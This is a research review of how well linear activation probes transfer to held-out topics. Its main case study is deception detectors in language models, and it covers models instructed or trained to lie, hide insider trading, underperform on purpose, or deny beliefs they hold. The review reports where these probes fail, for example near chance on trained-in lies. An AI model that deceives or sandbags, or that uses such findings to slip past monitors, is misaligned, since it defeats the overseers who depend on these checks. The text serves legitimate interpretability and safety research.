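In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on particularly simple instructed data. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the data consisted of true scientific statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, each inserted as the model's reply once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic regression learned to distinguish the two cases using the activations at every token of the reply except the last five. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another probe on role-play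 scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

The same statement appears in both classes, so its topic and wording cannot predict the label, and only the instruction differs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the replies contain no lies.

They then tested whether the probes worked on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading and underperforming on purpose. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2% but should not affect the AUROCs.

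The transfer from inserted facts to insider trading suggests that the probe detects more than the wording of an instruction. But it may respond to the topic of deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* quotes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as saying that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception, not only on whether the reply is deceptive. A useful test would compare a trader who hides the tip with one who admits to it in the same scenario.

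### "Told to lie" and "lied" as labels

How often the instruction and the lie coincide depends on how obedient the model is. Let h be the share of answers that are lies after the honest instruction, and d the share after the deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common and every answer is either true or false, the two labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − h) + d]

*The Truth Was Never Gone* derives this formula and applies it to a game in which a model reports a secret value of 0 or 1. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both the honest and the deceptive instruction, so h = 0, d = 1 and the labels agreed perfectly. No test on data like this can show which label a probe has learned. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, so the labels disagreed in about a fifth of cases. With enough such cases, a test can show which label the probe has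 learned.

If the inserted replies contain no lies, h and d are both 0 and the formula gives ½. A dataset of such replies can't show whether a probe detects lies, because it contains none. The paper includes one, made from replies that never mention the secret value. Probes still separated the two instructions, with AUROCs between 0.989 and 1.000 on a random split and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the games and the wordings of the instructions were new.

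The choice of instructions can affect a probe's performance more than anything else about the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which found that the pair of prompts used for training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among about 2,000 probes tested on the same data.

### Transfer between three kinds of deception

Kumar tested transfer between ways of producing deception, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset contained true and deliberately false answers to factual questions. Another contained role play, and the third contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. On new examples of the kind it was trained on, each probe was nearly perfect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for instructed lying and 0.982 for role play. Transfer to the other datasets was much worse:

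| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | Role play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lying | Contradicted belief | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role play | Instructed lying | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role play | Contradicted belief | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted belief | Instructed lying | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
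| Contradicted belief | Role play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The four column averages are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so only the largest model fits that trend. Some scores also change from well below 0.5 to well above it between model sizes. As noted earlier, widely separated groups of activations can produce such scores by chance, and testing random directions on the same data would help check this.

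Kumar retrained the probes for the 12B and 27B models at the layer that worked best for the test dataset, to see whether the choice of layer caused the failures. The average AUROC fell by 0.048 and 0.028. But the averages he gives for the original probes, 0.71 and 0.60, do not match the values in his matrix, so this check is hard to rely on.

The matrix shows that a probe trained on one of these datasets can be useless on another. It is weaker evidence that deception lacks a shared direction, because each probe could have learned a cue specific to its dataset, and Kumar does not report training a probe on two of the datasets and testing it on the third.

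### Does the probe notice when the model fails to lie?

In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in Kumar's factual dataset, the model was told to lie but its reply still contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these examples and scored them separately. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not. For the 27B model, the values were 1.000 and 0.998.

A probe that detected only lies could not have produced this result unless almost all the failed lies were real lies after all. If their share was f, and the probe ranked real lies perfectly but could not tell the other replies from honest ones, its AUROC would be

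f + ½(1 − f)

To reach 0.998, f would have to be 99.6%. Kumar's sorting is imperfect because it only checks whether the expected answer appears in the reply. It counted one reply that placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But such errors are unlikely to affect nearly every example.

The model might have intended to lie and failed, in which case a probe for intent would also score both groups alike. Kumar thinks the probe is more likely detecting the prompt. He also saw a possible sign of this problem in the AUROC, which exceeded 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers. He therefore chose probes only from later layers, but information about the prompt can persist there because the residual stream is a running sum.

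He also rejects the uncertainty of the model's provisional next-token predictions as a possible cue. Removing the part of the activations related to this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

Kumar's text-only baseline had an AUROC between about 0.48 and 0.56, so simple wording cues in the replies explain little. But the baseline presumably used only the replies, since the instructions would have revealed the label, so it does not test whether the probe detects the instructions rather than deception. The model's activations at the end of a reply can contain information from the whole conversation, so a fair baseline would need the instructions too.

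### Training on varied styles

Kumar also asked the models to reply in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a small child or a robot. On these replies, the average AUROC of a probe trained on ordinary replies fell to 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B model. When he added replies in four of the styles to the training data, the new probes' average AUROC on the other four styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

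For the larger model, most of the improvement came from changing layers. The original probe read layer 27, and the new one read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, and training on the extra styles added only 0.062.

The styled prompts also kept the original contrast, since each contained either "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by a request for a style. A probe could therefore learn to tell these two instructions apart in every style without detecting deception. The experiment shows that varied training data can make a probe less sensitive to style, but it does not show that the probe detects deception.

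Kumar, who worked alone, tested only one family of models, and others may behave differently. Researchers induced or constructed all the deception in the study, so the results do not show how well a probe would detect deception that arises on its own.

### Perfect transfer with a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that linear probes transferred perfectly across subjects in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Using 12 facts each from geography, science and history, a probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.00 on the other two. A probe trained on English lies also had an AUROC of 1.00 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

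But in the test of subject areas, all the lies followed the same role-play template, which began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise this template.

We can express this problem using the topic-wise difference. Let e be the effect of deceiving on the activations and i the effect of the instruction or template. If the template accompanies every lie and no honest answer, then for every topic k

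Δ_k = e + i

Transfer across topics excludes confounds that vary between topics. But a confound of format or instruction that is the same in every topic can itself produce perfect rank-one encoding, with all the topic-wise differences parallel and all alignment scores equal to 1, even if e is zero. Adding more topics doesn't help, because averaging over topics cancels only what differs between them.

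Researchers have to vary the template to detect such a confound. Nyoma suggests training on role play and testing on another of his set-ups, a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lie. He ran a similar test that also switched models. After converting activations to a form that can be compared between models, he found an average AUROC of 0.933 when he changed only the model family and 0.821 when he also changed how he elicited the lies. The second result suggests that the probe detects something besides one template, though this could still be a general feature of prompts that ask for falsehoods.

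Nyoma also tried to steer the model with the deception direction. Adding it to the activations for honest answers produced incoherent text instead of lies in all eight cases. Subtracting it from the activations for lies never restored the true answer. This small test provides no evidence that the model uses the direction to decide whether to lie.

### Separating falsehood from obedience

In the test described earlier, von Klinski and colleagues separated falsehood from the prompt by placing true and false replies after the same role-play prompt. To get the replies, they asked each model 1,486 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model answered both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a medieval physician.

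The researchers count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable, since an actor who plays a flat-earther is not deceiving anyone. A deception probe that does not flag role-played replies might therefore be working properly. The researchers chose the definition because a user receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

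They also built three tests that set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance:** the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it, as described earlier.

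The table shows AUROCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The "Own prompts" and "Same prompt" columns refer to the replies about the characters' beliefs.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
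| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The training data may explain the low scores for compliance. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction data, every "deceptive" example is therefore also disobedient. The chat data have the same problem, because the user asks for a fact and a false statement does not comply. A probe that detected only disobedience would do well on both training sets and then flag the true answers in the compliance test.

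The training data for von Klinski and colleagues' probe, in the last row, break this link. They include questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, preceded by an instruction to always answer "No". The researchers inserted both possible answers and labeled each by whether it was factually correct, so in these examples the true answer always contradicts the instruction.

This is the same remedy as adding negated statements to plain ones. Conflicting examples made up a third of the training data, so by the formula given there, a difference-in-means probe would keep a third (1 − 2 × ⅓) of its original weight on obedience. Logistic regression can reduce this weight further because it is trained to classify the conflicting examples correctly.

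A perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising for a probe trained on such conflicts. The improvement on the characters' replies is better evidence, because the training data contained no role play. To find its cause, the researchers started with a probe trained on statements outside a chat and changed one part of the design at a time. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, raised the AUROC with the same prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Putting the statements in a chat lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding conflicting instructions on the same two topics raised it to 0.975. Most of the gain over the original probe therefore came from the change of token, but the conflicting examples produced almost all the gain on the compliance test, from 0.105 to 1.000.

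With the same prompt, the new probe's average AUROC was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on the other Gemma model. It was weakest on fictional characters, with 0.693 for a wizard from *Harry Potter* on Gemma 3. An existing probe did slightly better on Gemma 3, at 0.934. It was trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, so the prompt could not predict the label in its training data either.

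The game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much such conflicts in the training data can affect probes. In it, a model is supposed to report a secret value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The researcher rewarded Gemma-2-9B for doing this until it deceived the rival every time. Probes trained only on conversations with the ally, where the true answer is also the required one, had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with the rival. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

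The activations therefore still contained the true value, even though the first probes seemed to show the opposite. But the prompt stated the value, so the second probes may have detected a copy of it. They were also trained on about twice as many examples.

### Replies that the model did not write

Many of these datasets contain off-policy replies, which researchers insert instead of letting the model generate its own. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) studies how such training data affect probes. Off-policy replies may also have affected the results of von Klinski and colleagues' test, because the researchers took the true replies from the ordinary assistant and inserted them after the role-play prompt.

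Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, in which both replies followed the ordinary assistant prompt and the false one was off-policy. Seven of the nine existing probes scored higher than they had with the role-play prompt. The score of a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" rose from 0.328 to 0.991. So off-policy text alone does not ruin these probes.

Whether a reply is off-policy could still act as a cue. A probe that partly treated off-policy replies as lies would score lower when the true reply is off-policy than when the false one is, and those seven probes showed this pattern. The results are also consistent with the probes relying on likelihood or compliance, since both reverse in the same way between the two tests.

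### Lies without an instruction

Researchers can remove the instruction to deceive from the prompt by training the model to deceive. Cooney and colleagues wrote system prompts that described a hidden behaviour, collected and edited the replies, and then trained models on those replies without the system prompts. One of the 13 models assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers' evidence that the denial is a lie is the model's written reasoning before the answer, which includes both the belief and the plan to deny it.

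Three detectors had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. The two older methods, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe, were close to chance on the trained models. The best detector was a probe on the follow-up question "Did you lie?". A language model that read the written reasoning scored higher, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

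We would expect this fall if the probes had relied on the instruction, but it could have other causes. The trained models lied about their own behaviour and knowledge instead of trivia, and training may have altered their activations. Cooney and colleagues could separate these causes by giving the untrained models the original system prompts and asking them the same questions as the trained models. If the probes worked on the untrained models and failed on the trained ones, the difference in subject matter could not explain the failure.

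## Which other concepts have been tested on held-out topics?

Besides truth, deception and political sensitivity, researchers have tested probes for a model's preferences, the intent behind a prompt, language proficiency, the urgency of patients' questions and grammaticality. Some of these probes work almost as well on held-out data as on familiar data, while others barely beat a simple baseline. Depending on the study, the held-out data was a single topic, a whole dataset or a language.

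### Preferences between tasks

When a language model has to choose between two tasks, such as solving an equation and writing a story, it picks some tasks quite consistently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used such choices to give each of 6,000 tasks a utility, a number that is higher when the model picks the task more readily. The tasks came from five sources, including real conversations with ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then trained linear probes to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the prompt.

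Utility is a number rather than a yes-or-no label, so the researchers measured the correlation r between predicted and actual utilities. A language model sorted the tasks into 14 topics, and for the stricter test the researchers trained on 13 topics and tested on the remaining one. For Gemma-3-27B, r was 0.867 on new tasks from familiar topics and 0.834 on held-out topics. For Qwen-3.5-122B, the corresponding values were 0.943 and 0.872.

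These losses raise the share of variation that the predictions leave unexplained (1 − r²) from 25% to 30% for Gemma and more than double it for Qwen, from 11% to 24%.

The scores on left-out topics are also easy to misread, because Gilg and colleagues pooled the predictions for all 14 topics before computing r. If half the variance in utility lay between topics and half within them, a probe that predicted each topic's average perfectly but could not rank the tasks within any topic would still have a pooled r of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Predicting the average for an unseen topic is a real achievement, but such a probe could not predict which of two mathematics problems the model prefers.

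### Why does the text baseline fall further behind?

As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns texts into vectors representing their content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen-3.5 did better than this baseline on familiar topics, and by a wider margin on left-out topics.

The researchers do not explain why. One possibility is that the baseline relies more on rules that hold only within a topic, such as a preference for short coding tasks, while the model's own activations contain more of an evaluation that works the same way everywhere. The earlier model of a partly shared concept shows how this would widen the gap. Take 13 training topics, b = 6 and σ = 1, and let the shared part be larger in the activations (a = 2) than in the text vectors (a = 1):

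| Data | Familiar topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Model's activations (a = 2) | 90% | 78% |
| Text vectors (a = 1) | 83% | 60% |
| Gap | 7 points | 18 points |

That model is for yes-or-no labels, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. A simpler explanation is that the embedding model may represent some topics less well because it is much smaller than the two models it is compared with.

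### Changing the preference while the task stays the same

A better way to rule out topic as an explanation is to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma either no special instructions or a prompt that made it play an evil character, and inserted replies that carried out harmful and harmless tasks. Without the evil-character prompt, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. With the prompt, it scored them 1.15 higher. A text baseline applied to the same conversations scored harmful tasks 3.23 lower without the prompt and 1.01 lower with it. In Qwen, the probe's difference also shrank but did not reverse.

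They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make a character either love or hate a subject. When the two versions were compared, the probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The task's topic can't explain this result because it never changed, but simpler signals could, such as positive words about the subject.

The preference probe also separated true from false statements, although its training labels did not concern truth. The average scores for true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. When the prompt told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the order reversed, with a gap of 1.84 standard deviations. A truth probe could therefore be partly detecting which statements the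 model favors, in which case it would fail when a prompt changes those preferences.

### Does the preference vector affect choices?

Gilg and colleagues call the probe's weight vector the preference vector. To test its effect, they added it to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the vector's sign. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

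This is a large effect, but the researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results. They also estimated the vector from all topics, so the experiment does not show that a direction learned on some topics can steer choices on another. Steering also did not work in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, it moved the choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the Qwen probe predicted preferences more accurately.

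Gemma's choices do not seem to depend on the direction either. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, compared with 75% to 97% when they removed a random direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation over many other directions.

They also removed the direction, trained a new probe, and repeated this several times. The new probes still predicted preferences well on familiar topics, but transfer to left-out topics collapsed after the first removal. The researchers conclude that the later directions encode topic-specific confounds. These directions could instead encode topic-specific parts of the preference itself, the same ambiguity Bürger and colleagues faced with cities.

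The evidence for a shared direction is that transfer was good before the removal. As with the truth probes, the collapse alone is weak evidence of how much the topics share.

The second direction failed on new topics but did transfer to new personas, the characters that a prompt can make a model play. Its median correlation with the personas' preferences was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first direction.

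### Personas as another kind of domain

In the persona experiments, where the training data covered more domains, a probe trained on Gemma's ordinary choices predicted the evil character's utilities with r = 0.243, even though the two sets of utilities were negatively correlated (−0.146). Across seven personas, every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than expected from the similarity of their tastes. The average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was only 0.09, so here too a low cosine did not rule out transfer.

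When the number of training tasks was fixed at 2,000, the average r on a held-out persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This fits the model of a partly shared concept.

Probes did not always transfer when training, rather than a prompt, created the persona. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer between the original model and the retrained one, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In a smaller Llama model, probes did transfer to versions trained to have various characters. Training both models to have the same character, using the same method, would show whether the model or the training made the difference.

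### Malicious intent across 29 datasets

Leaving out a dataset is often a harder test than leaving out a topic, because the source, format and style of the examples change too. *Latent Undertow* trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and scams, from harmless ones. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on a random split. When one of 29 datasets was left out at a time, the average was 0.814 over the seven left-out datasets that contained both classes. More complex probes did better, and the best, which weighted information from every token in the prompt, reached 0.918.

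The other 22 datasets each contained only one class, so a prompt's source usually revealed its label. A classifier that recognised the dataset and always guessed its more common class would be right on every prompt from those 22 datasets and wrong on about 11,000 prompts from the remaining seven. Its accuracy across all 168,440 prompts would be about 93%, without any information about intent. The actual probes exceeded 99%, so they had learned more than this, but a random split cannot show how much of their accuracy came from recognising the dataset.

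Results also varied far more between left-out datasets than between random splits. The standard deviation of accuracy over the left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the type of probe. The paper contrasts this with about 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, but that figure comes from the AUROC (99.80% ± 0.01%), which is a different measure from accuracy, and it is in percentage points.

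The single-class datasets also increase the spread in accuracy, because a shift in all scores can reduce accuracy to zero on such a dataset, compared with 50% on a balanced one. All five types of probe scored below 3% on one collection of harmless conversations about using software tools, so they flagged nearly all of them as malicious. Thresholds don't explain all of the differences between datasets, because the linear probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, had a standard deviation of 0.164 over the seven mixed datasets.

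With a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 over 29 datasets, the 95% interval for average accuracy on a new dataset is about ±0.10 to ±0.11.

### Language proficiency across learner corpora

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* tested whether probes on seven embedding models could predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. It used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages. Proficiency was measured on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery), with C1 and C2 combined.

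The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the true level:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared distance / squared distance expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All probes averaged 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 on a left-out collection, a fall of about 35% (the paper gives 37.9%).

The baseline used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. It scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on left-out collections, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The opposite happened with preferences, but the two studies used different baselines. Sentence length means the same thing in every collection, whereas a text embedding contains much topic-specific information. The studies would be easier to compare if each had used both baselines.

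The probes may have used essay topic as a stand-in for skill, but topic may not be the main reason their performance fell. A new collection also changes the rating method, the mix of levels and, in most cases, the language. The paper cites work by Chi and colleagues (2026) that tested probes on new topics with similar writers. On essays by American students, those probes kept a QWK of about 0.67 when the researchers held out whole essay questions.

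A narrower mix of levels can lower QWK even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose half the predictions are off by one level, the rest are right, and each level is predicted as often as it occurs. In a test set with the same mix of levels as all nine collections together, QWK would be 0.79. In the Italian collection, where 775 of the 806 texts are at two levels, it would be 0.23. The narrower mix also affects the baseline's QWK, which fell by 0.110, so the probes' fall of 0.208 probably overstates how much they depended on topic.

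The largest Qwen3 embedding model did best on familiar data but not on new data. A linear regression probe on it fell from 0.677 to 0.377, while one on the much smaller E5-Large fell only from 0.640 to 0.520. These scores come from the best layer, so they may be slightly high by chance.

### Patients' questions, paired within topics

*CG-Probes* tried to prevent topic confounds. It aimed to grade cancer patients' questions, typed into a hospital's Czech website, on three scales from 0 to 2. Medical urgency measures whether a symptom needs action, psychological urgency measures distress and suicidal intent, and topic sensitivity measures how emotionally heavy the subject is. The probes used the output vectors of embedding models, and each direction was a difference in means.

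On 90 real questions from topic clusters that were not in the training data, the best probes had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.65 for medical urgency, 0.81 for psychological urgency, and only 0.49 for topic sensitivity. The QWK between two oncologists was 0.78, 0.96, and 0.82 for the same three concepts.

The pairing of training questions explains much of this difference. A harmless partner on the same topic existed for 79% of the most urgent questions for medical urgency and 54% for psychological urgency. No sensitive question had such a partner for topic sensitivity, so the researchers compared most of them with the average of all administrative questions. Topic accounted for 81% of the variation in the topic-sensitivity probe's scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two kinds of urgency.

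But better pairing could not fully solve the problem, because sensitivity is a property of the topic itself. Comparing only questions on the same narrow topic removes the concept along with the confound. A leave-one-topic-out test still makes sense for such a concept, since a probe trained on questions about fertility and prognosis could classify a question about end-of-life care as sensitive. Success would require the sensitive topics to share something that other medical topics lack.

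The paper does not report scores on a random split, so we can't tell how much the probes' scores dropped on new topics. For each scale, the researchers also used the same 90 questions to choose the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction. For psychological urgency, those combinations scored from 0.09 to 0.81, so the best one may do worse on new questions.

### Grammaticality across constructions and languages

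Grammaticality is easier to separate from topic, because changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical. For example, "These dogs like to jump" becomes ungrammatical when "like" is changed to "likes". Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used such pairs to train difference-in-means probes on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

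The full transfer matrix covers 40 datasets, each testing one kind of error. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. With activations from the end of the sentence, between 8% and 94% of the probes succeeded, depending on the model. Larger models generally did better. Leaving out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon as the training data hardly changed these rates, but accuracy was 6.6% higher when the training and test data shared a phenomenon. With activations from the word where the error appears, the difference was 14.0%.

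Li and Kim also trained control probes on the token just before the error, where the two sentences do not yet differ in grammaticality, and found no signal.

A probe for grammaticality might only detect how probable a sentence is. Li and Kim therefore trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, their accuracy on ordinary test data should have fallen to chance or below, but it fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

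Li and Kim then trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In two Llama models, almost as many of these probes succeeded as probes trained in the test language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, far fewer did. The Llama models' multilingual training data may explain the difference, but results from five models are weak evidence for this.

The success rate can also make transfer look better than it is, because a probe needs only about 55% accuracy to count as a success. Even with training data in the same language, average accuracy on the non-English datasets was about 61%. All the probes used the last layer, and Li and Kim note that other layers might do better.

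### Is there a pattern?

To compare the concepts roughly, we can take each score's lead over chance and ask how much of it survives on held-out data. Preference probes kept 96% of their lead in Gemma and 92% in Qwen. The linear probe for malicious intent kept 63%, and the proficiency probes kept 65%. (Correlation, AUROC and QWK are different scales, so small differences between these percentages mean nothing.)

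The preference study held out topics from the same five sources as its training data, while the intent and proficiency studies held out whole sources. Comparing their results therefore doesn't establish that models represent preferences more uniformly than intent or proficiency. Gilg and colleagues also retrained their preference probe without each source in turn, and the new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original, but they did not report how well those probes predicted preferences on the missing source.

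Truth and deception probes also transfer well between topics that share a template, but often poorly between datasets or ways of producing lies. So how much worse a probe performs on held-out data may depend more on what the researchers held out than on the concept.

Results from the urgency and grammaticality probes suggest that pairing examples within topics may help too, but no study here trained the same probe with and without pairing. The evidence is too uneven to tell which concepts transfer best. A fair comparison would test several concepts in one model, first holding out topics within a source and then holding out whole sources, and would use the same text baseline each time.

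| Concept | Model | Topics or datasets | Familiar data | Held-out data | Text baseline | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Gemma-3-27B | 14 topics | r = 0.867 | r = 0.834 | Below the probe, with a larger gap on held-out topics | Cues common to the five sources |
| Preference | Qwen-3.5-122B | 14 topics | r = 0.943 | r = 0.872 | Below the probe, with a larger gap on held-out topics | Cues common to the five sources |
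| Malicious intent | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 datasets | AUROC 0.998 | AUROC 0.814 (7 datasets) | Not reported | Style and source, which usually reveal the label |
| Language proficiency | 7 embedding models | 9 collections | QWK 0.587 | QWK 0.379 | QWK 0.446 familiar, 0.336 held out | Essay topic, language, rating method |
| Medical urgency | gemini-embedding-2 | 460 topic clusters | Not reported | QWK 0.65 | Not reported | Style of synthetic training questions |
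| Psychological urgency | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 478 topic clusters | Not reported | QWK 0.81 | Not reported | Style of synthetic training questions |
| Topic sensitivity | gemini-embedding-2 | 733 topic clusters | Not reported | QWK 0.49 | Not reported | Topic itself |
| Grammaticality | 5 models | 5 languages besides English | About 61% accuracy | Slightly fewer successful probes in Llama, far fewer in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B | Not reported | General acceptability of the sentence |

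## How can a probe be trained to find what topics share?

Researchers have tried to make probes transfer better to new topics by changing the training data, the fitting method, and the activations used as input. Each change addresses only some of the faults described earlier, and none can find a shared direction if the topics don't have one.

### More topics or more examples?

Training a probe on more topics makes it less likely to fail on new ones, because cues that work in only a few topics become less useful and the parts of the concept's direction that differ between topics partly cancel out.

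*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tested this in 2024 with 49 truth datasets in 17 groups of similar tasks. The researchers trained probes for Llama 2-7B-chat on 41 datasets from 14 groups and tested the probes on the eight datasets from the other three groups, which covered factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy was about 70%, compared with 51% to 54% for probes trained only on TruthfulQA. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65%.

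Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added groups of tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, since 10 from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Ten per dataset is only about 410 training examples in total, so variety probably explains most of the improvement.

The earlier model of a partly shared concept suggests why. Suppose a difference-in-means probe has N true and N false training statements, spread evenly over K topics. The private directions add b²/K to the squared length of the probe's direction w. Estimation error adds 2σ²m/N, where m is the number of directions in which activations vary. Both terms only add noise on a new topic. Dividing the same statements among more topics reduces only the first term.

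With a = 2, b = 6, σ = 1 and m = 100, a probe trained on nine topics with 100 true statements each reaches 75.7% accuracy on a new topic. Using ten times as many statements from the same nine topics raises accuracy only to 76.0%. Using ninety topics with 10 true statements each, the same total as at first, raises it to 82.4%.

Later evidence also favors variety but does not always separate it from quantity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models trained on all three kinds of task did best, but each added task also brought more examples.

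How much variety helps depends on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation, and language models wrote training examples for each kind. When the training examples were the same kind as the test conversations, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 of them to achieve half its possible improvement.

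The concepts differed in how well one kind of example could replace another. The table gives medians for synthetic training examples, with results for real ones in brackets.

| Concept | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | Share of the improvement that remains without the tested kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 (0.87) | 95% (95%) |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 (0.75) | 90% (76%) |
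| Instruction followed | 0.80 (0.59) | About 67% (51%) |

For high-stakes situations, training on extra kinds of examples added almost nothing. For instruction-following, the extra kinds helped largely because they included the kind the probe was later tested on. Including that kind is useful in practice, but the improvement does not show that the probe found something common to all kinds. It is also unclear whether the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found something common to all kinds.

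The near-perfect transfer for high-stakes situations may be partly due to subject matter, because two of the four test sets are medical. For harm, three of the four test sets pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detected only the topic would score at chance on those three.

### How many topics are enough?

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) answer this question in theory. They assume that at least one available classifier does reasonably well in every domain and that the training domains are a random sample. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. Their method chooses the classifier whose worst error across the training domains is smallest.

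With n training domains, this classifier may still miss the target error on some new domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of such domains is at most a constant times

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Here d is the size of the largest set of domains for which the available classifiers can produce every combination of successes and failures. If d is large, success on the training domains is weak evidence of success on new ones. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can do much better.

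The formula does not include the number of examples per domain, which affects only how precisely a researcher can estimate each classifier's error in that domain. Once these estimates are good enough, more examples from the same domains provide no information about other domains.

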